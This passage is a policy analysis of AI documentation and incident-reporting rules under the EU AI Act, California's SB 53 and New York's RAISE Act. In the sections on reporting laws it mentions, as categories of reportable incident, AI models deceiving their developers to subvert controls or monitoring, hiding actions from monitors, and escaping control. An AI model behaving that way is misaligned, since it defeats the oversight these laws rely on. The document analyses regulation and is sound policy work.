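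Headcount is also a weak guide to how much an inspector needs to know. A company with 60 staff could supply triage software to all forty hospitals in the example, while a manufacturer with 5,000 might use a high-risk system only to screen its own job applicants. The rule makes more sense as help for companies without compliance departments than as a measure of risk. The European Parliament and Council left Annex IV in force for everyone, so an authority could argue that a simplified answer must still contain the substance of what Annex IV requires.

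### The delays to December 2027 and August 2028

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until the rules apply, a provider has no duty under the AI Act to keep the technical file, so an inspector has no right to a document containing the information listed in Annex IV.

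The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. This reasoning has some merit. Under Annex IV, a company that follows harmonised standards can list them, but without standards it must describe its own solutions in detail. Starting in 2026 would have meant longer files that were harder to compare.

The Commission had proposed flexible start dates. The rules for listed uses would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after. The dates now in the law would have been the latest possible. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready.

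It is less clear whether the register is delayed. The regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the registration duty is in Section 5 and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which sets out what systems are high-risk or exempt, is in Section 1. A company can hardly register a decision made under a rule that does not yet apply, so the register will probably remain nearly empty until December 2027.

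Some of the lost visibility will be permanent. The act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same model. Legislators delayed the start date by sixteen months, to December 2027, which extended the exemption to systems launched during those months and gave companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns. Read literally, the exemption also covers incident reports under Article 73.

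If the triage software was already in hospitals by then, the company's duties would depend on whether the January 2028 update was a significant design change. The best evidence would be a record of what changed between versions, but the company would have to keep that record, as part of its technical file, only if the change was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. That deadline may cover software sold to public hospitals, but not software designed only for private ones.

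The documentation required for AI in products may shrink before anyone has to write it. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on technical documentation. Legislators have also moved machinery out of the act's direct scope, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. Neither change may reduce protection, but the documentation can become less informative even if products remain equally safe.

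## Who sees the documentation of general-purpose AI models?

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The delays to the high-risk rules did not affect these duties. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a provider must keep ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XII lists what it must give to downstream providers, the companies that build products on its model. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data. Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both annexes but must still publish the summary.

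### The Model Documentation Form

Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can cover most of both annexes with one form, the *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the code's transparency chapter. Crosses beside each field show who may see it. The groups of fields below follow *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD.

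| Group | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names, dates, earlier models it builds on, proof of authenticity | The same | All except proof of authenticity |
| Model properties | Architecture, design, inputs and outputs, exact size | The same, with size as a range and no input or output limits | Architecture, inputs and outputs, size as a range |
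| Distribution and licences | All channels, licences, and extras such as code | Channels and licences | Channels and licence types open to them, and extras |
| Use | Intended uses and usage policy | The same | The same, plus hardware, software and integration |
| Training process | Methods and reasons for design choices | The same | Nothing |
| Data | Sources, selection, amount, content, cleaning, checks for bias | The same, with rounder amounts | Types, sources and cleaning |
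| Computation | Amount and training time | The same, rounded | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy for training, computation for use | The same | Nothing |

Only downstream providers receive the fields meant for them without asking. Officials receive nothing until the AI Office requests it, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for fields that are "strictly necessary" for the task. An official who only wanted to compare every company's answers would struggle to justify asking for them.

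The form is fairly short, with recommended lengths for written answers totaling about 3,000 words, although some figures, such as energy use, may take a company more time to obtain. It has no fields for evaluation results or adversarial testing, which Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. The Code covers both in its safety chapter.

Different readers see some facts at different levels of precision. Suppose a company trains a model with 412 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations over 94 days. If the company reports each figure at the minimum precision allowed, its readers see the following.

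| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 410 billion | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | – |
| Training text | 17 trillion tokens | 20 trillion | Same as public | More than 10 trillion |
| Computation | 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Training time | 90 days, plus chip-days | 3–6 months | – | – |

Rounding doesn't save the company any work, because it has to enter these figures twice. The purpose is presumably to protect confidentiality. Little is lost, since an authority inspecting hospital software will rarely need the exact number of parameters.

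Under the form, downstream providers are not entitled to a more useful field, the description of measures against bias. Suppose the ambulance-notes tool from the previous section runs on this model. Its maker can find out what types of data the model's provider used, where they came from and how the provider cleaned them. But if the tool turned out to be high-risk, its maker would have to describe discrimination risks in its own technical file without the bias field. The maker could test the tool on notes about different groups of patients, but if the tool did worse for one group, the maker might not be able to tell whether the model's training data were the cause. A national authority could get the bias field through the AI Office, so the inspector might know more about the model than the company under inspection.

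### How the drafts changed

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) added the form so that companies could record everything in one place. The final version of the chapter kept the form and the same number of measures.

The clearest cut was to the Code's performance indicators, which would have measured whether a company was keeping its commitments. The overview of the same draft, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contains none. The drafters wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. A written report can explain more than an indicator, but is harder to compare across companies.

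The training-data summary had a separate history, in which the main dispute was over copyright. When the AI Office presented its preliminary template, Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* explained that developers had become reluctant to disclose their data while rightsholders wanted more transparency. The office then considered comments from 111 stakeholders.

Open Future, a European think tank, had published its own blueprint for the template. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the final version adopted the blueprint's categories of data sources and its principle of covering every stage of training. But the AI Office asked for broad ranges instead of the exact sizes and composition that Open Future had proposed. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so one dataset in that range can be 10,000 times the size of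 another.

### The public summary of training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the final template. The level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and the type, such as text or images |
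| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled itself | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the largest 10% of domains |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, from which services, and the type |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; otherwise a description |
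| Anything else | A description |

The company must also describe how it respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. It doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, because the Commission considers the way companies select and combine data commercially sensitive. Licensed data gets the least detail, on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whose journalism the model was trained on.

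The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". This overstates what companies must disclose about licensed data, since a company can comply by ticking "yes" and "text".

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text. If a company used 50 public text datasets of equal size, each would supply 2%, and the company would not have to name any of them.

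Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a dataset's contents reveal little about the practices and reasoning behind it. The Model Documentation Form covers some of this, including how the company selected its data and why it made its main design choices, but those fields are only for officials.

### What a list of the largest domains leaves out

Suppose a company's crawler collects ten trillion tokens from a million web domains. The second-largest domain supplies half as much text as the largest, the third-largest supplies a third as much, and so on. These figures are invented, but domain sizes on the web are normally very uneven. A large company must list the top 10% of domains by size. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

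| Company | Domains listed | Share of the text | Domains left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100,000 | 84% | 900,000 |
| Small or medium-sized | 1,000 | 52% | 999,000 |

Coverage of 84% is good for a researcher studying what kind of text went into the model, though the company doesn't have to state how much each domain supplied. The list is much less useful to rightsholders, because nine out of ten site owners can't tell from it whether the company used their work. The largest missing site would have supplied nearly seven million tokens, or roughly five million words, which could be several years of a local newspaper.

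The newspaper could ask the company directly. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions, but it doesn't require them to.

Trade secrets explain the cut-off for listing domains better than reporting burden does, since a full list would show competitors where to look for data. A company already has to measure its domains to find the largest, so publishing the rest of the names would add almost no work. The same argument applies to the lower limit for small companies, which the Commission justifies as a way to keep their burden proportionate.

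The wording of the 10% rule has also caused uncertainty about its scope, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The template refers to 10% of domain names, but if the company in the example read this as the domains that supply 10% of the text, it would list only two.

A company can avoid listing domains by using somebody else's crawl. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so the company gives only the dataset's name and a link. Outsiders can search the archive, but only if they know which version the company used.

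### What companies have published

In late 2025 the largest developers published very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data with new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The disclosure duty already applied, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggested that companies were exploiting the delay in enforcement.

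Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but they found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that didn't claim to be the required summary. They checked each document against up to 242 criteria, gave one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and put more weight on the criteria they considered most important. One researcher scored the documents and a second verified the scores.

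| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness means readers can find, understand and act on it. Microsoft answered a question about its data in the Phi-4 document by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

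These scores mainly measure how well a company filled in the template. Bria says it trained its model only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure, and the researchers didn't count criteria that didn't apply. So Bria could score 95% for usefulness without naming any rightsholders.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). But no provider had named the websites it crawled, so disputes about the 10% rule had made no practical difference. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped.

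The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Google used one document for a whole family of models, which makes it difficult to tell what data went into each model.

By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The grades reflect the lab's own view of what the law requires, and the AI Office might accept less, but anyone can see when a summary is missing its list of domains.

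### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The training-data summary covers only part of what outsiders might want to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data and energy use to how many people use a model. A foundation model is much the same thing as a general-purpose one. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

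The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of this fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, which probably lowered the average too. But some of the decline comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

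Companies scored worst on the index for disclosing the resources that go into a model, mainly data and computation, with an average of 9.2 points out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most three points each, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. The Model Documentation Form covers many of the same facts, including data size, training time and energy, so officials can request much of what companies are least willing to publish. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the index, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter.

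A company's rank in the index does not reliably indicate whether it has published the EU summary. IBM came first, with 95 points for Granite 3.3, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four newer Granite models. xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14 points, but the lab has graded summaries from both. Companies earn points in the index by answering researchers' questions on many subjects, while the lab looks for a single legal document.

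### Is it enough to keep the file ready?

The best argument for leaving files with companies is secrecy. A central archive describing the design and training of every leading model would attract hackers, and officials' duty of confidentiality would not stop them. Companies can also keep their own copies current, while a submitted copy goes out of date the next time the model changes.

The burden of submission is a weaker argument, because a company has to write the documentation anyway and sending it takes minutes. Officials wouldn't need much time to read it either. If the AI Office received one file for each of the 80 summaries and 46 models on the lab's tracker and spent two hours on each, it would need about 250 hours, compared with the 6,582 hours a year that NHTSA expects to spend reading crash reports.

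The main argument for submission is that nobody outside a company can tell whether a file the company keeps to itself is complete, or even exists. The AI Office's first formal requests illustrate the problem. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. Officials could see that a summary was missing because the law requires companies to publish it, but they would have had no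 such warning if a company had never filled in its Model Documentation Form.

Getting documentation by request can also be slow. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores the Commission's first request risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second. A national authority investigating a harmful product would also have to wait for the AI Office to request the documentation.

However, a larger submission would not have answered all of the Commission's questions in August. The Commission also asked some developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The form has no fields for these topics, and its designers could not have predicted everything officials would want to know a year later.

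The two approaches can be combined. Companies could send the AI Office a few fields when they release a model, such as its name, the amount of computation, and the date and version number of the full file, and keep the rest for inspection. The office would then have a list of models whose companies claim to have a file, and could check a random sample without first suspecting anyone. It would need the power to request whole files for these checks, which is hard to reconcile with the form's "strictly necessary" rule.

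## How did frontier AI reporting laws change between proposal and statute?

In the United States, reporting duties for the most capable AI models have changed with almost every draft, usually becoming narrower. The texts compared here all use roughly the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. California and New York call models above the threshold "frontier models" and the companies that train them "frontier developers".

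| Text | Trigger | Fields | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | A very large training run or computing cluster, existing or planned | Training activity, security, who holds the model, safety-test results | Quarterly | Commerce Department | None |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | An event that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Not listed | 72 hours | Attorney General | Redacted safety records |
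| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Three kinds of harm, plus some deception before any harm | Four | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Redacted safety frameworks, anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Critical harm, or an event showing a higher risk of it | Three | 72 hours | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division | Redacted safety plans |
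| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Four | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as SB 53, plus a list of large developers |

### The federal duty and its end

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training frontier models, or planning to, had to report that work to the Commerce Department. They also had to report who held each model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their locations and computing power.

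In September 2024 Commerce proposed turning this into a quarterly report. A company would have had to notify the department of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report in a later quarter would have had to confirm that in a nil report.

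Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies and expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. At the hourly cost that NHTSA used for crash reports, each company would have spent about $42,000 a year. AI engineers earn more than car engineers, so this may be an underestimate, but SB 1047 was written for models that cost over $100 million to train, and $42,000 is less than 0.05% of that.

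President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposal. A White House fact sheet that week called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. Commerce's own estimate gives little support to that claim if burden means staff time. The security risk was a better objection, since a government file on where each company keeps its model weights and how it guards them would be very useful to a spy.

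After the revocation, officials no longer received advance notice of training runs. The state laws that followed require companies to describe a model when they release it, to summarise the risks of models they use internally, and to report certain incidents. None requires a company to disclose what it plans to train next or to report a new computing cluster. SB 53 partly restored reporting of safety-test results by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

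### SB 1047 and its replacement

SB 1047 would have required companies to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" even if nobody had been hurt. The term covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

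Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the next bill, includes his veto message. Newsom argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He objected to the bill's scope and safety standards rather than to incident reports. The expert group he then appointed recommended combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

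SB 53 accordingly lets members of the public report critical safety incidents and requires frontier developers to do so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
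- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

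The harm requirement was added late. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm" as one of several amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. The amended bill is dated 5 September 2025, six days before the committee's hearing. Two industry groups opposed SB 53 outright, three more opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

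The effect is clearest with some invented events.

| Event | SB 1047 and the first RAISE text | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | No report |
| A safeguard against weapons advice fails, and the company repairs it before anyone exploits it | Report, on the same condition | No report |
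| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors during ordinary work | Probably a report, on the same condition | Report, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does this in a test designed to provoke it | Possibly a report | No report |
| A model escapes control and causes $400 million of damage, but no injuries | Probably a report | Probably no report |

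The most serious loss of coverage concerns the theft of model weights. Copying the weights does not itself injure anyone, so a company would have to report the theft only if someone later used the stolen model to hurt people and the company learned of the connection. By then officials could do little about the theft. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report such thefts, so the Commission may learn from a Californian company of a theft that the company has no duty to report to California.

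There is a reasonable case for a harm threshold. A company can usually establish whether somebody was injured, whereas deciding whether an event "demonstrably increases" a risk takes judgement, and a cautious company might report every failed safeguard. The case is weak for the theft of model weights, though, because a theft is definite and presumably rare. Legislators could have kept theft as a reporting trigger without asking companies to judge how much it increased risk.

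SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines the same term more broadly. There, a theft of model weights counts if it leads to loss of property, even if the model isn't a frontier model. But this definition only determines which employees the chapter protects. An engineer responsible for preventing such a theft may therefore have legal protection for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, even though the company has no duty to report the theft.

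The deception clause, by contrast, can require a report before anyone is hurt. SB 1047 would probably have covered much of the same behaviour under autonomous action, but SB 53 lists deception explicitly, which makes it harder for a company to overlook. The clause applies only when the model deceives its developer, so deceiving a customer or an outside tester isn't enough. It excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but apparently covers deception that turns up in a test of something else, such as hacking skill. The company also decides whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials will see only the episodes that it decides meet this standard.

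### What California officials receive

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer doesn't have to send that warning to the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may learn of the emergency two weeks later.

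The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Assembly committee's analysis calls the statement a detailed description, which is more than the law requires. The law lists no fields for the model's name or version, the cause, the number of people harmed, or what the company has done since. The list is a minimum, so the office can add questions.

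*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), introduces the state's reporting portal to the public. Developers and the public can submit incidents confidentially, and the page lists summaries of internal risk as the other kind of report. It doesn't list the questions on either form.

The four statutory fields are useful to an office that wants to know whom to call but poorly suited to an investigation, especially since a California developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. If the first report gives the cause as unknown, the state could receive no further report. The EU's code makes follow-up reports compulsory.

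The field for internal use was a useful addition because companies often use a model for months before releasing it, and a form designed around customers would miss incidents from that period. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies' internal models are often more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

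Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer could propose a yearly summary and argue that this was reasonable, and officials might then read about a risky model only after the company had replaced it. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

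SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large ones. A company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue must therefore report, yet faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. The Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations is not behind the frontier.

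The other gap would open if the federal government created its own reporting system. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state duty, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. This would spare companies duplicate work, but it could leave the state with only the information federal officials chose to share.

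### What the public can read

SB 53 requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risk and, if they change it materially, to publish a justification within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers' reports need only seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. These items take little work to provide and contain no information about the model's dangers. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

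A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 does not expressly grant that right, so an official may first need grounds for an investigation.

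Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request government documents. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and the Legislature argued that releasing details from the reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report during an attack, but the exemption has no end date and covers every report, including those that contain nothing dangerous.

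According to the committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models. Late in the process, the September amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the state. Readers can still learn from a company's framework how it says it assesses internal models, but not what the assessments found.

From 2027, the public's main source on incidents will be a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information from the Office of Emergency Services to the Legislature and governor. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may contain little more than a count. If two incidents occurred in a year, any detail might identify the company, so officials would have good reason to leave details out. The count also covers only reports that the office has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers, but it does not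 have to review those from the public.

Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given outsiders some basis for trusting the documents. Whistleblower protection is a partial substitute, since it covers staff who work on these risks and go to the Attorney General. However, the same round of amendments removed this protection for contractors, who may include some of the outside specialists who test models.

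### New York's first text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started much closer to SB 1047. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the act's threshold for critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. Companies also had to report thefts of model weights, failed controls, autonomous behaviour and unauthorised use if these incidents gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

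The report had three fields: the date, the reasons the event qualified, and a short, plain statement. California's law requires almost the same three fields, plus the question about internal use.

According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original act would also have required companies to give their safety protocols to the relevant authorities, review those protocols every year, and record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a requirement for third-party audits was dropped before the Legislature passed the bill.

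Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing most of the text with California's. City & State (2025) reports that this version gave companies 15 days to report incidents and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators refused to weaken the bill this much. The final deal adopted California's definition of an incident but kept the 72-hour deadline, which also starts when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

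Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) records that the amendment was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If a company finds logs on 1 March 2027 that give it good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms this on 11 March, its New York report is due on 4 March. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so the California report is due on 16 March if a well-founded suspicion is enough, or on 26 March if the company must have confirmed the incident.

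New York officials will therefore receive reports sooner than California's, but about far fewer events than the first text would have covered. The amendment removed the duty to report thefts and failed controls that hurt nobody, and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. But harmonisation lets companies apply one definition in both states, and lets officials compare reports knowing that both states count the same things.

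*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) adds that the governor wanted to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under the amended act, a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This may make companies more willing to report, but officials can also expect reports that blame a customer or supplier.

### What New York added

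The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, goes further than California's law in several ways.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risk | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule set by the company | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule agreed with the office |
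| Sharing those summaries with other authorities | No express power | Allowed |
| Company reports under an accepted federal rule instead | No copy to the state required | Copy to the state at the same time |
| Register of large developers | None | Public list |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Adding reporting duties | Mostly left to the Legislature | The office can do so through regulations |

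The register comes from a disclosure statement that large developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people. Companies renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay fees that fund the office. These fields take little work to complete, and they tell officials which companies are covered. Without that information, officials could hardly notice that a company had failed to report.

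In the ownership field, a privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while one with a publicly traded parent must list only owners of at least 50%. Few public companies have an owner that large, so these developers may often leave the field blank. Shareholder filings under federal law would provide some of the missing information.

New York can also share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. Narayan proposes that it do so through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let officials in other states, including those with no reporting law, read them securely without new legislation. Companies would have nothing extra to write. The public would gain no access, because New York exempts the reports from its freedom-of-information law, even when it shares them.

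The office could use its power to make rules to restore some of what the amendment cut. The act mentions requirements to provide information after an incident and to send safety frameworks to the office. A rule on post-incident information could produce the account of causes that neither state now requires, and a rule on frameworks would bring back part of the original duty to give safety plans to the authorities.

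The state spent the second half of 2026 setting up the office, which it calls DIGIT. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General had created a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

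Adding fields to the reporting form would not help with models the law doesn't cover. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on training computation can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a freely downloadable model often can't see what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

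That would bring in far more companies, many of them small. Matias and Zhang acknowledge the cost and recommend infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. Newsom made a similar objection to computation thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 kept the threshold and added a revenue test for its heavier duties. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered without a new law.

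### Federal proposals and voluntary reports in late 2026

Federal law could still override both states' laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a narrower duty, officials could lose even the reporting fields that remained after the negotiations.

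*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no federal law had replaced the 2023 reporting duty by September 2026. One of the two proposals in Congress it describes would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Because companies would have to report even attempts, this proposal would restore much of the pre-harm reporting in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, though perhaps not the reporting of thefts by outsiders.

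The other proposal would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. Officials might obtain some of the safety-test results and security details that Commerce wanted in 2024, but only if they asked for them. As Merken and Scarcella describe the proposals, neither would bring back advance notice of training runs.

An older rule may bring to light some model thefts that neither California nor New York requires companies to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, which could include the theft of a valuable model. The disclosure would cover the scope and financial effect of the breach, but it would be of limited use for working out what the thieves could do with the model.

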